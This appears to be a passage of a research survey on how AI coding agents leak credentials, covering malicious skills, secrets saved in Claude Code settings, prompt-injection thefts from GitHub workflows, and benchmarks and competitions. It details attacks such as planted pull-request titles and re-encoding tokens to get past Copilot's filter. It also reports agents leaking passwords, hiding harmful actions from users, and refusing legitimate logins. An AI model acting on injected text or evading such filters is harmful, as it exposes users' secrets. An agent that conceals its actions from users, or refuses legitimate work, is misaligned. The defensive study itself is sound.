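The static analysis picked out 2,847 of its 3,156 candidates from the code alone, including skills that print credentials, so the figure also doesn't mean that a search of the code would miss three-quarters of the cases. Reading the description seems to have mattered more for deciding which candidates were real leaks than for finding them.

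### Skills built to steal

Attackers were behind the 83 malicious skills, but the person who installed one could be doing routine work. One skill, advertised as a weather forecast tool, read the user's credential file and sent it to an outside address. The mismatch between its description and its code was deliberate.

The most common malicious technique, found in 55 skills, gave an attacker remote control of the machine, which can expose far more than one key. Thirty-four skills disguised part of their code to evade scanners, and 37.3% of the malicious skills combined several techniques. For instance, a cryptocurrency trading skill hid a command that downloaded a program, which imitated a macOS password request and watched the clipboard for keys.

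SkillsMP removed all 83 after Chen and colleagues reported them.

### Passwords saved with approved commands

Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most commands. If a user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule in a file called `settings.local.json` inside the project's `.claude` folder. The rule can be a pattern that covers many commands, or it can be one exact command, including any password or token in it. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives the example of a harmless-looking command that requests a list of issues and includes an access token.

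In early November 2026, Apiiro searched public GitHub for this file. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that Apiiro found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 held at least one real secret. Those 1,122 copies contained 1,379 distinct secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 AWS keys. Apiiro also searched older versions of the file, saved chat transcripts and a related settings file that teams share on purpose. This brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories.

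Only about 1% of the current files held a secret, so most approved commands were harmless. Some of the secrets were serious, such as the owner password for a medical-records app's database. Apiiro did not test whether the credentials still worked, but one organisation confirmed that its key had been live. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two of Anthropic's current models and concluded that the fault was in Claude Code, not the model. A safety test of the model alone would therefore not have found the fault.

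To guard against this, Claude Code adds the file's name to the developer's personal Git ignore list when it creates the file. That list stays on one computer, so it doesn't protect copies of the project on other machines. It also doesn't protect a folder that becomes a repository later or a file that someone has already committed. If Claude Code had added the name to the project's own ignore list, copies of the project would have included the protection.

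The file's location also makes it easier to commit by mistake. In its documentation, Anthropic tells users to commit most of the files in the `.claude` folder so that their team can share them, but lists `settings.local.json` as one of the exceptions. A security practitioner writing for ironPeak approved commands after glancing at them for half a second, and later discovered that he had committed the file with secrets in it.

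Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the forum Hacker News that Claude Code had not historically removed secrets from what it saves, and that the team was looking into ways to prevent the leaks. He recommended secret scanning on GitHub and auto mode, which doesn't require users to maintain permission rules. When a reader pointed out that auto mode could cause the same exposure, he agreed. The team planned to try having auto mode catch such commands and building a basic secret scanner into Claude Code. Neither change has a date, according to Xataka's *Pulsar “Sí, y no vuelvas a preguntar” en Claude Code parecía inofensivo*. Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025.

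Cherny also argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code configures Git to ignore the ones it creates. GitGuardian's evidence contradicts this. The company examined about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). Apiiro also found that Claude had co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories. The gaps in the ignore list explain how files that Claude Code wrote could become public.

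GitGuardian looked at everything uploaded since January 2025, including files later removed, and counted 31,088 secrets in 23,276 repositories. Of these secrets, 5,343 worked when GitGuardian detected them. The monthly count peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October.

GitGuardian doesn't know what caused the drop. A general move away from coding agents is unlikely to explain it, because Xataka reports that agents' share of pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) on GitHub rose from 17% in March to over 40% in September. Leaks through this file had fallen by 92% before Apiiro's finding drew attention to them.

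The file also appears outside GitHub. The security firm Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, and found the file in 428 of them. Bdtechtalks reported in *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* that thirty packages contained live credentials.

### Why copies outlive a fix

People often share skills by forking a repository, which creates an independent copy. Deleting a credential from the original does not remove it from existing forks. Chen and colleagues report that developers fixed 91.6% of the cases in which a credential was written into a skill, yet credentials removed from 107 repositories were still present in more than 50 forks. Malicious code spreads the same way. One harmful program appeared in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 skill names.

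Even without a fork, the original repository keeps its history. Developers can rewrite that history to remove a commit, but Aqua Security researchers found in 2024 that deleted and overwritten code can remain accessible inside GitHub and similar services, according to Help Net Security's *Developer errors lead to long-term exposure of sensitive data in Git repos* (2024). GitHub Archive, an outside service, also logs public commits, including ones that developers later try to delete, according to tl;dr sec.

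Secrets also get copied into packaged software. GitGuardian found 613 secrets from Claude Code's settings files on Docker Hub, which distributes programs bundled with everything they need to run. One token appeared in 559 versions of a single package. Its owner could hardly track down every downloaded copy of the token, but cancelling it would make them all useless.

### Whether Claude Code makes leaks more common

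GitGuardian reported that 3.2% of public commits made with Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits that year. This comparison doesn't establish that AI coding tools caused the higher rate, but *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, states that they "doubled the rate of secret leaks".

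The length of the commits could explain most of the difference. From April 2025, commits made with Claude Code were about twice as long as the average. If secrets occurred at the same rate in every line of code, doubling the length would raise the leak rate per commit from 1.5% to about 3.0%, close to the 3.2% that GitGuardian reported. In that case, Claude Code would leak secrets no more often per line than people do, though each of its commits would be more likely to contain one.

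The projects may differ too. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* argues that developers who build quickly with AI connect their programs to more outside services, each of which needs a key. Someone building the same kind of program by hand might leak just as many keys. GitGuardian could also identify Claude Code's work only when the commit named Claude as a co-author. Any AI-assisted commits without that label ended up in the baseline, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

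The gap also closed during the year. GitGuardian reports that Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 per 1,000 in December, about the same as the human rate. It links the improvement to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. A change in who was using Claude Code could also explain it, since monthly commits grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December. It is unclear whether commit length contributed, because GitGuardian states in one passage that the lengths evened out by the end of the year and in another that Claude Code's commits remained larger.

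The annual and monthly figures are also inconsistent. GitGuardian's 28.65 million new secrets divided by 1.94 billion commits is 1.5 per 100, so its percentages appear to be secrets per 100 commits, not the share of commits that contain a secret. But Claude Code's annual average, 3.2 per 100, is higher than its peak month, 3.1. GitGuardian must have counted the two in different ways, and it does not explain how in the report.

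GitGuardian cautions that developers control what they commit, so leaks ultimately reflect human decisions. This is a reasonable point about responsibility, but a tool can still contribute to a leak by making a mistake more likely, even if a person approves the result.

Chen and colleagues offer similar evidence with a similar weakness. In about 72% of the cases where a credential was written into a skill, the commit messages showed signs of AI assistance. They don't give the figure for skills without this flaw, and people who write skills for agents probably use AI assistance often anyway. A better test would compare the same developers on similar tasks with and without AI assistance.

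The evidence of cause is much stronger for saved commands, because Apiiro reproduced the behaviour and GitGuardian recognised the exact form of the rules. But these files account for little of the gap in 2025. GitGuardian attributed about 258,000 of that year's leaked secrets, or 0.9%, to commits made with Claude Code. It counted 31,088 secrets leaked through the settings file over nearly two years, including 12,535 in April 2026 alone.

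## How attackers obtain credentials through agents

Attackers can find keys that leaked during ordinary work, or they can cause a leak by writing something that an agent will read and act on. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for this second kind of theft: text from an outsider reaches the model's prompt, the agent runs where it can reach credentials, and the agent has tools that can fetch a credential and send it somewhere the outsider can see.

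The theft requires all three conditions. An attacker who can't get text into the prompt can't give the agent instructions. If the agent can't reach any credentials, the instructions may make it misbehave but can't make it reveal a key. If the agent can read a key but has no channel to the outside, the attacker can't learn it. A developer therefore only has to remove one condition, and can choose the one the task needs least.

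But many jobs seem to need all three. For example, an agent that answers bug reports from the public has to read them, needs a key to call its model, and posts its answers publicly.

### Three agents in GitHub workflows

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in a repository, such as someone submitting a pull request or opening an issue (a bug report or feature request). Project maintainers now put agents into workflows to review changes and answer issues. They also store the secrets that the workflow needs, typically an API key for the model and a token for working in the repository.

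Aonan Guan, a security engineer, first found a way to steal these secrets through Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for security flaws. He then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test agents from Google and from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. He described the three attacks in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026):

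| Agent | Where the outsider's text entered | What the agent could reach | Where the secret came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token | A comment on the pull request, and the workflow's log |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Title and comments of an issue | A Gemini API key | A public comment on the issue |
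| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | A hidden part of an issue | Four credentials held by another program on the same machine | A file in a new pull request |

Anthropic's software copied the title of the pull request straight into Claude's prompt. It put no limits on Claude's tools, and any command that Claude ran inherited the workflow's environment variables, including the secrets. Guan wrote a title that contained instructions to run commands. Claude ran them, and the software posted their output as a security finding.

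In the Gemini attack, the team added a fake version of a trusted prompt section to an issue, and the agent published its own key. The model receives both the real section and the fake one as text, so it cannot reliably tell them apart.

Copilot was harder to attack, because GitHub had added three protections outside the model. The first removed secrets from the environment of any command that Copilot ran, but the programs that had launched the command still held those secrets, and the command could inspect them. The second scanned Copilot's work for text that looked like a token before uploading it, so Guan had Copilot re-encode the output so that it no longer looked like one. The third was a firewall that blocked most websites. It had to allow GitHub, because Copilot delivers its work there, and the stolen credentials were sent out through GitHub too.

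In the Copilot attack, someone at the project also had to assign the issue to Copilot. GitHub's normal display hid the instructions, so that person would have seen only a harmless request. In the other two attacks, opening a pull request or commenting on an issue could start the agent automatically, so the attacker could choose when to attack and could try again. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page usually has to wait for an agent to visit it.

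Not every repository with such an agent is exposed. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows triggered by pull requests from forks, which removes the second condition. Some projects override this default because their workflow can't run without a key.

### How the companies responded

Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 and eventually rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity. It paid him $100, changed its documentation, and blocked the one command he had used to find the secrets. Guan points out that another command can retrieve the same information. Anthropic now describes the tool as "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and recommends that a maintainer approve outside contributions before any workflow runs on them.

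Google paid $1,337. To fix the problem, it added warnings to the system prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. GitHub at first closed the Copilot report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had designed the filter to prevent this attack. GitHub then reopened the report, paid $500, called the problem an architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions.

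Blocking a command or adding a warning stops one version of an attack but leaves all three conditions in place. Anthropic's advice on approval is better because it addresses the first condition, if maintainers follow it. But the advice is poorly suited to a tool that checks submitted code for vulnerabilities, because submissions from strangers most need checking.

By mid-April 2026, none of the three companies had published a security advisory about the attacks or assigned them a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Scanning tools rely on these entries to warn people about old software. In *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), Guan said that some users had tied their workflows to a vulnerable version and might never learn that it was vulnerable.

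Google did publish an advisory on 24 April, for two related flaws that other researchers had reported in the same software. GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026) rates their severity at 10, the maximum. One flaw was that Gemini CLI, when it ran unattended, automatically trusted the settings files in the folder it was working on, even if a stranger had submitted them. The other was that one of its modes ignored the user's list of permitted commands, so a user who permitted one harmless command permitted every command. Google's update fixed both flaws, but some existing workflows would stop loading their settings or fail silently until their owners adjusted them.

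In June, Microsoft (2026) reported a flaw in another Anthropic product, the Claude Code GitHub Action. Anthropic had removed secrets from the environment of commands that Claude ran, but had not protected the separate tool that Claude used to read files. Microsoft found that the agent could read the workflow's Anthropic key through that tool. Anthropic has since made the tool refuse to open the files involved. The Copilot filter had failed in much the same way, because it blocked only one of the ways the agent could reach a secret.

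### How many workflows are exposed

Fendley and colleagues built JAW to find out how common the weakness is, since three demonstrations can't establish that. The program searches for vulnerable workflows and attacks private copies of them that contain fake secrets.

JAW first works out whether an outsider can start the agent, and what an issue or comment must contain to do so. It then runs the workflow with marked text to see where the outsider's words end up in the prompt and how the software has altered them. Next it tests the agent's tools, since some that are visible to the model are blocked. Finally, a language model writes an attack based on these findings, and JAW revises the attack according to how far it got.

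JAW examined 112,568 workflows from active repositories and found 4,174 (3.7%) that it could hijack. Many of the workflows contained no agent, so the share among those with an agent must be higher. The vulnerable workflows relied on 15 shared components, including official ones for Claude Code and Gemini CLI. A flaw in a shared component can expose many projects, and one fix can protect them. When the paper appeared, Fendley and colleagues had received seven acknowledgements and seven fixes or mitigations.

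*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), a separate study of 1,033 components that use AI, identifies a less obvious route, in which the outsider's text influences the model's answer and a later script in the workflow uses that answer. If the script has tools, an agent with none could still cause a theft, so anyone who removes an agent's tools also has to check where its output goes.

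### Leaks that need no planted instruction

An agent can hand over its credentials without being told to. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, browse the web and run commands. They made a website for a fictional pie business and told the agent to fill in a form there, which asked for an email address and other routine customer details. The agent filled the email field with the entire contents of its credential store, including passwords, API keys and GitHub tokens.

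The model behind the agent was dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model designed to work without the usual safety restrictions, so the result is weak evidence of how often a leading model would make this mistake. Kirk and Daly give no failure rate. They work for Okta, which sells products for controlling access, including access by agents. The result does show that if an agent holds secrets and can submit forms, an attacker may need only a website with a form. Stronger models have a similar problem, as the deceptive login pages in the inbox test showed.

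An exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, revealed about 1.5 million agent tokens. An intruder could have taken them without fooling or even messaging an agent. Better training or limits on the agents' tools would not have helped, because the tokens leaked from a service that the agents' owners did not run. Moltbook needed to secure its database, as any website should.

A flaw that became public in August 2026 exposed secrets after agents had finished using them. Companies that offer reasoning models hide the models' written reasoning from users. OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data*, another AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes the flaw, which affected the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers used weaker models to extract the hidden reasoning, along with API keys and passwords, from encrypted blocks.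 This method could recover thousands of private items from public logs.

A short, automatically written summary is weak evidence, and it doesn't separate credentials from other private items. But the path is plausible. A developer who published a log might well have thought an encrypted block was safe to include. If so, checking the readable part of the log for passwords would have missed the ones in the reasoning. Keeping credentials out of the context window would have avoided the problem, since a model can't write down a key it has never read.

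### What each remedy stops and costs

Developers have five main ways to prevent these thefts:

| Remedy | What it can stop | What can get past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Many planted instructions and careless disclosures | New wording, or a theft that looks like part of the job | Some refusals of legitimate work |
| Human approval | Agents that strangers start, and unusual actions | Hidden text, later edits and approval by habit | Delay and staff time |
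| Narrow permissions | Use of tools and accounts that the task doesn't need | Misuse of those it does need | Setup for each task, and failures when limits are too tight |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen key after it expires | Use within minutes of the theft | A system that issues and renews keys |
| A broker that holds the key | Theft of the key from the agent | Harmful requests that the broker permits | Another system to build and protect |

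Human approval works only if the person sees what the agent will receive. In the Copilot attack, the person saw a harmless request, but the agent received additional instructions. Fendley and colleagues describe another way around approval, in which the attacker submits something harmless, waits for a maintainer to approve it, and edits it before the agent fetches it. A workflow could prevent this by giving the agent a saved copy of what the maintainer approved.

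People also give approvals that last too long. In one of Kirk and Daly's tests, the user had chosen "always allow" for certain items in Keychain, Apple's password store. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could then retrieve a Wi-Fi password and send it to an attacker over the messaging app Telegram. As with the commands that Claude Code users approved permanently, an approval that was once reasonable stayed in force after the circumstances changed.

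Narrow permissions work best as a list of what the agent may do. Guan argues against listing what it may not do, because an attacker only has to find something the list missed. A code reviewer that never needs to run commands shouldn't be able to run any. But even a short list of permitted actions can allow more than it appears to. The Gemini workflow that Fendley and colleagues attacked permitted only a few commands, including some that display or search files. Linux also makes the settings of running programs available as files, so a command for displaying text could display a key stored in those settings.

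Settings that protect one copy of a credential are similarly limited. *GitInject* (2026) describes a workflow component that writes the repository's token to disk, where an OpenAI agent could read it. Turning this off defeats the attack with almost no downside, but it doesn't protect keys that the agent can find elsewhere, such as in another program's memory.

Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with them, though they don't prevent the theft. A token that expires in an hour is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day. An attacker with automated tools may still be able to use it in time, since someone used the fake AWS keys about two minutes after they were planted on GitHub. Kirk and Daly recommend avoiding long-lived tokens, but note that supplying short-lived access becomes difficult for a company with hundreds of agents.

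A broker is a separate program that uses a credential on the agent's behalf. The agent sends a request without a key, and the broker checks that the request is allowed, adds the key and forwards it to the service. The agent gets back only the result. Even an attacker who takes complete control of the model will find no key in the agent's environment.

GitHub uses this design in Agentic Workflows, a newer system for running agents in repositories. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists "don't trust agents with secrets" as one of the system's four security principles. InfoQ (2026) reports that each agent runs in its own container, a sealed-off environment with restricted network access, while credentials pass through proxies and gateways outside the container. GitHub also holds an agent's proposed changes and removes any secrets from them before publishing. The system therefore addresses both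 the second and third conditions, and can still let the agent read what strangers write.

A broker can't check whether the agent has a good reason for a request that the broker's rules permit. If the agent may delete files in a repository, an attacker can try to get it to delete them through the broker. A broker therefore needs narrow permissions too. But an attacker using the broker can do only what it allows, and only while the agent is running, whereas someone who steals the key itself can use it from another computer until it expires or its owner cancels it.

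For credential theft, this makes a broker with narrow permissions the strongest of the five remedies. It would probably have prevented the pie-shop leak as well, because the agent would have had no passwords to paste. However, someone has to connect the broker to every service the agent uses, and the broker becomes a valuable target because it holds many keys. A developer with one agent and one cheap API key may sensibly settle for a token with few permissions and a spending limit.

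### Why training leaves a remainder

Safety training prevents many leaks. Kirk and Daly found that agents built on Claude often recognised suspicious requests and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation. In *GitInject*, direct requests for a token failed against both Claude and Gemini when they came in the text of an issue. However, leading models were less resistant when such requests came in a pull request, so a model that passes a test with one kind of document can still fail with another.

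Training a model to ignore all instructions from strangers would not work either, because following some of them is the agent's job. To fix a broken login page reported in an issue, for example, the agent has to read the steps that reproduce the fault and try them. The model must judge which requests belong to the task, and an attacker can disguise a theft as one of them. JAW wrote its attack on the Gemini workflow as a bug report with some routine diagnostic steps.

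An attacker can also split a theft into requests that each look acceptable. Kirk and Daly tried this with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, assuming the attacker had taken over the user's Telegram account. The agent considered it unsafe to send a token through Telegram, but agreed to display it on the user's own screen. The attacker then reset the agent and asked for a screenshot. The reset had erased the agent's memory of the token, which its caution depended on, so it sent a screenshot that included the token.

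Then there is repetition. Suppose that training makes a model refuse 99% of attempts, so each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is:

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 100 attempts and about 95% after 300. Real attempts aren't independent. A model may refuse the same message every time, which helps the defender, but an attacker can learn from each refusal and change the wording. When a comment on a public issue is enough to start the agent, each new attempt takes very little effort.

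Fendley and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of learning on nine combinations of workflow component and model. JAW needed an average of 1.0 to 2.3 rounds to get past the model's training and the warnings in its prompt. Completing the theft, which also required getting past any software restrictions, took 2.3 to 6.0 rounds. The sample is small, and newer models than the ones tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, may take more rounds. JAW did best when it had exact information about which tools worked. Without that information, it failed to complete the theft in four of the nine combinations, even though it got past the model's training in all nine.

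Training remains useful for decisions that the other remedies leave to the model. If an agent emails customers, a broker can keep the email password out of its reach, and a permission can restrict the agent to known addresses. Neither prevents the agent from attaching a file that a particular customer should not receive.

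## Testing agents for credential leakage

Access limits can keep many credentials away from an agent, but an agent that signs in to websites for its user has to decide where to send a password. Testers measure how often agents get this wrong by giving them fake credentials and recording where the agents send them.

### How a test scores a leak

Each fake credential is unique, as in the sandbox Chen and colleagues used for agent skills, so testers can trace it. Software outside the agent's control records what the agent sends, and a program searches that record for the fake values and checks where each one went.

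For CredLeakBench, the test with the inbox and deceptive login pages, Ahmed and colleagues kept a log that the software could add to but not alter. The scoring program compared short codes computed from the submitted values with those for the fake credentials. It did not use the agent's final message, because an agent might call a site suspicious after giving it the password, or claim to have signed in without submitting the form.

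Exact matching suits credentials, because a password with one wrong character doesn't work. But it would miss a password that the agent encoded before leaking it, as Copilot did with the tokens that Guan stole. This matters little in CredLeakBench, because its agents couldn't run code, but a test of coding agents would also need to look for common encodings.

### Matched real and deceptive sites

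Ahmed and colleagues invented 15 services in eight categories, such as banking, health and shopping, and gave each an official address and a login page. They paired every scenario involving a deceptive site with a legitimate version that kept the same service, style of request and safety instructions but used the official address. An agent that can tell the two apart should sign in only at the official address.

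Each deceptive site had one of eight flaws. Some addresses had a spelling mistake, a look-alike letter or the wrong ending. Others had the service's name under an unrelated domain, consisted only of numbers, or belonged to a different service from the one on the page. The remaining sites had the correct address but used an unencrypted connection or triggered a certificate warning, which browsers show when they can't confirm a site's identity.

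In the directed setting, the user gave the agent a link and asked it to sign in. The autonomous setting was the inbox task, in which one email led to a real or deceptive login page. All seven models used the same few tools, and the team ran every scenario three times:

| Model | Directed: leak rate | Directed: false-refusal rate | Autonomous: leak rate | Autonomous: false-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
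| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

The last three figures for Llama are averages across four styles of request. Qwen and Llama are small models, so their high leak rates are weak evidence about larger models that anyone can download. When a deceptive login page led to a second page, the agents filled that in too, entering identity and financial details as well as the password.

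### Leakage against completed work

Every model leaked less in the autonomous setting, but every model also signed in to fewer legitimate sites. Balanced accuracy combines the two rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{(1 - \text{leak rate}) + (1 - \text{false-refusal rate})}{2}$$

Opus 4.8's balanced accuracy is $(0.688 + 0.934)/2$, or 81.1%, in the directed setting and $(0.982 + 0.117)/2$, or about 55%, in the autonomous setting. An agent would score 50% by never signing in anywhere, which leaks nothing and completes nothing, or by signing in everywhere. Opus's leak rate of 1.8% in the autonomous setting therefore came mostly from inaction, and its balanced accuracy there was the lowest of the seven models. Sonnet 5 had the same leak rate but completed three times as many legitimate tasks.

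Balanced accuracy treats a leak and an unfinished task as equally bad, which few users would accept if the leak exposed a bank password. Suppose a leak is $k$ times as bad as an unfinished task, and a share $q$ of login pages is deceptive. If an agent could behave either as Opus did in the directed setting or as it did in the autonomous one, the cautious behaviour would be better when:

$$k > \frac{(1-q) \times 0.817}{q \times 0.294}$$

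The two decimals are the rise in false refusals and the fall in leaks. CredLeakBench has equal numbers of real and deceptive pages, so $q = 0.5$ and caution is worthwhile if a leak is more than about 2.8 times as bad as an unfinished task. If only one login page in 100 were deceptive, a leak would have to be about 275 times as bad. The value of caution therefore depends on how often the agent meets deceptive pages, which the benchmark sets artificially.

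The false-refusal rate also needs careful interpretation in the autonomous setting. It includes every legitimate run in which the agent submitted no form, even if it told the user about the email and left the decision to them. The user had asked only for help with the inbox, so many people would prefer being told about the email to having the agent sign in to their bank unprompted.

An agent can also be both unsafe and unhelpful. In the autonomous setting with no safety guidance, GPT-5.6-luna gave account details to 43.8% of the deceptive sites but signed in to only 12.5% of the real ones.

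The user's wording had a large effect. When the user asked GPT-5-mini to make sure a site was genuine before signing in, its directed leak rate was 9.4%, compared with 59.9% for a neutral request, but its false-refusal rate rose from zero to 46.9%. Six of the seven models leaked less often when the request was urgent than when it was neutral. The urgency may have resembled a scam, but the test did not examine the cause.

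### Checking the address

In some scenarios, Ahmed and colleagues gave the agent the official address and told it to compare this with the page's address before entering a password. In the directed setting, this help reduced GPT-5-mini's leak rate from 71.9% to 22.4% and its false-refusal rate from 25.0% to 1.6%. Five of the seven models improved on both measures. General advice to act safely helped much less, and Opus leaked slightly more often with this advice.

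The improvement on both measures suggests that much of the trade-off came from missing information. An agent that doesn't know the official address has to trust the link or refuse it, and either choice will sometimes be wrong. Using invented services made this worse, because the model couldn't recall their addresses from training, as it might for a large bank. In half of the directed scenarios, the agent had no official address to consult. Sonnet 5 leaked credentials to 34.4% of the deceptive sites whose addresses differed from the real one only in the ending, compared with 6.2% of those with a misspelled address. Leak rates would probably be lower for well-known companies, but not for small firms the model has never come across.

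Checking the address did not solve the problem of unencrypted connections. In the directed setting, all seven models submitted details over an unencrypted connection in more than 80% of cases. Opus did so in 90.6%, compared with 9.4% for misspelled addresses. An unencrypted page can have the correct address, so an agent can follow the instruction to compare addresses exactly and still expose the password. With the address check, Opus leaked in 12.0% of deceptive scenarios and Sonnet in 12.5%. Unencrypted connections made up 12.5% of these scenarios, so they probably account for nearly all of the two models' remaining leaks.

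Unlike in phishing, the password in this kind of leak goes to the right organisation, but someone who can read the network traffic along the way can copy it. Without these cases, Sonnet's directed leak rate would be about 10%, half the published figure. The agents saw only the page's address, text and form fields, whereas a person's browser would normally mark the page as not secure.

A harness could itself refuse to submit a password unless the address matches and the connection is secure. Ahmed and colleagues tested instructions and, in the directed setting, a tool the agent could use to check an address. With the tool, leak rates still ranged from 12.5% to 62.5%. Neither safeguard could block a submission, so the model still decided whether to submit the password, and a model can ignore a warning or apply a rule too broadly. In the autonomous setting, a stricter instruction to release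 information only to official addresses reduced Gemini's leak rate from 16.7% to 6.2% but raised its false-refusal rate from 31.2% to 87.5%.

### Finishing the task safely

A deceptive email may be about a real need, such as a bill that is due. The recovery setting tests whether an agent can ignore the deceptive link, find the official site and sign in there. Ahmed and colleagues counted a run as a recovery only if the correct password reached the official site and no account details reached the deceptive one. Recovery rates ranged from 0% to 27.7% across 672 scenarios in which recovery was possible.

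GPT-5-mini did best, but it still leaked credentials in 10.4% of the scenarios. It recovered in 38.1% of cases when the user's stored account details included the official sign-in link, and in 17.3% when it had to find the official domain in an earlier email. Urgent requests also raised its recovery rate, to 54.2%. It never recovered when the user was cautious, but some cautious requests told the agent to get confirmation first, so stopping may have been correct.

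Opus never recovered and never leaked credentials. In the full set of 768 scenarios, which includes some where recovery was impossible, it alerted the user 722 times. Gemini recovered 88 times, but in 559 scenarios it did not leak credentials, alert the user or try the official site. For someone with a bill to pay, Opus's behaviour could be more useful, even though Gemini recovered more often.

Some agents both signed in to the official site and leaked credentials in the same run. Qwen did this in 35 runs, and in 12 of them it leaked the credentials after reaching the official site. A tester who stopped recording at the successful login would have missed those 12 leaks.

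### Two public competitions

CredLeakBench generates its deceptive pages in advance, so they can't adapt to an agent's weaknesses. In a public competition, people write attacks, see what fails and try again. Gray Swan AI, which sells red-teaming to AI developers, has run several of these competitions.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. AI judges scored the attacks first, and participants could appeal to human experts.

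The category closest to credential leakage was confidentiality breaches. In one scenario, the agent worked as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records and a rule against looking up anyone but the current user. The participant had to obtain another patient's records. Attacks in this category succeeded 17.1% of the time overall, with a rate of 7.8% when participants typed the attack directly and 29.8% when they planted it in material the agent read. These figures cover all kinds of private information, so they don't show how often agents leak passwords specifically. The rates are also per session, and a session could presumably contain many attempts, since only about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded.

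The second competition covered only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the two main rounds, at least one attempt succeeded against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

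In most scenarios, an attack had to meet two conditions to count as successful. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an LLM judge checked whether its final answer hid this from the user. Concealment matters because many users read only the final answer, but a password sent to an attacker is compromised even if the agent tells the user. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and also met the concealment condition in about half of those. The published rates for Opus imply that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate, which counts only attacks that met both conditions. The headline rates therefore understate how often attacks got the agents to take the harmful action.

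Dziemian and colleagues break down their results by model, type of agent and attack strategy, so the 2025 competition gives more direct evidence on confidentiality. Agents that used specialised tools, such as those for online shopping or healthcare, were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operated a screen and 2.5% for coding agents. The coding scenarios used transcripts from real coding tools, which Dziemian and colleagues suggest may have looked more like the models' safety training.

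Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on the paper, and its Claude models did best. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, which limits how far Anthropic's involvement could have favoured Claude. But the comparison isn't entirely even, because the organisers turned off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models but not in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How well attacks transfer between models

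Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on a strong model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

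The 2025 competition followed the same pattern, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Some attacks needed almost no changes to work in other scenarios or on other models. In the second competition, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the agent's surroundings as a simulation. Together, they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who found a similar attack for stealing credentials could use it against many products.

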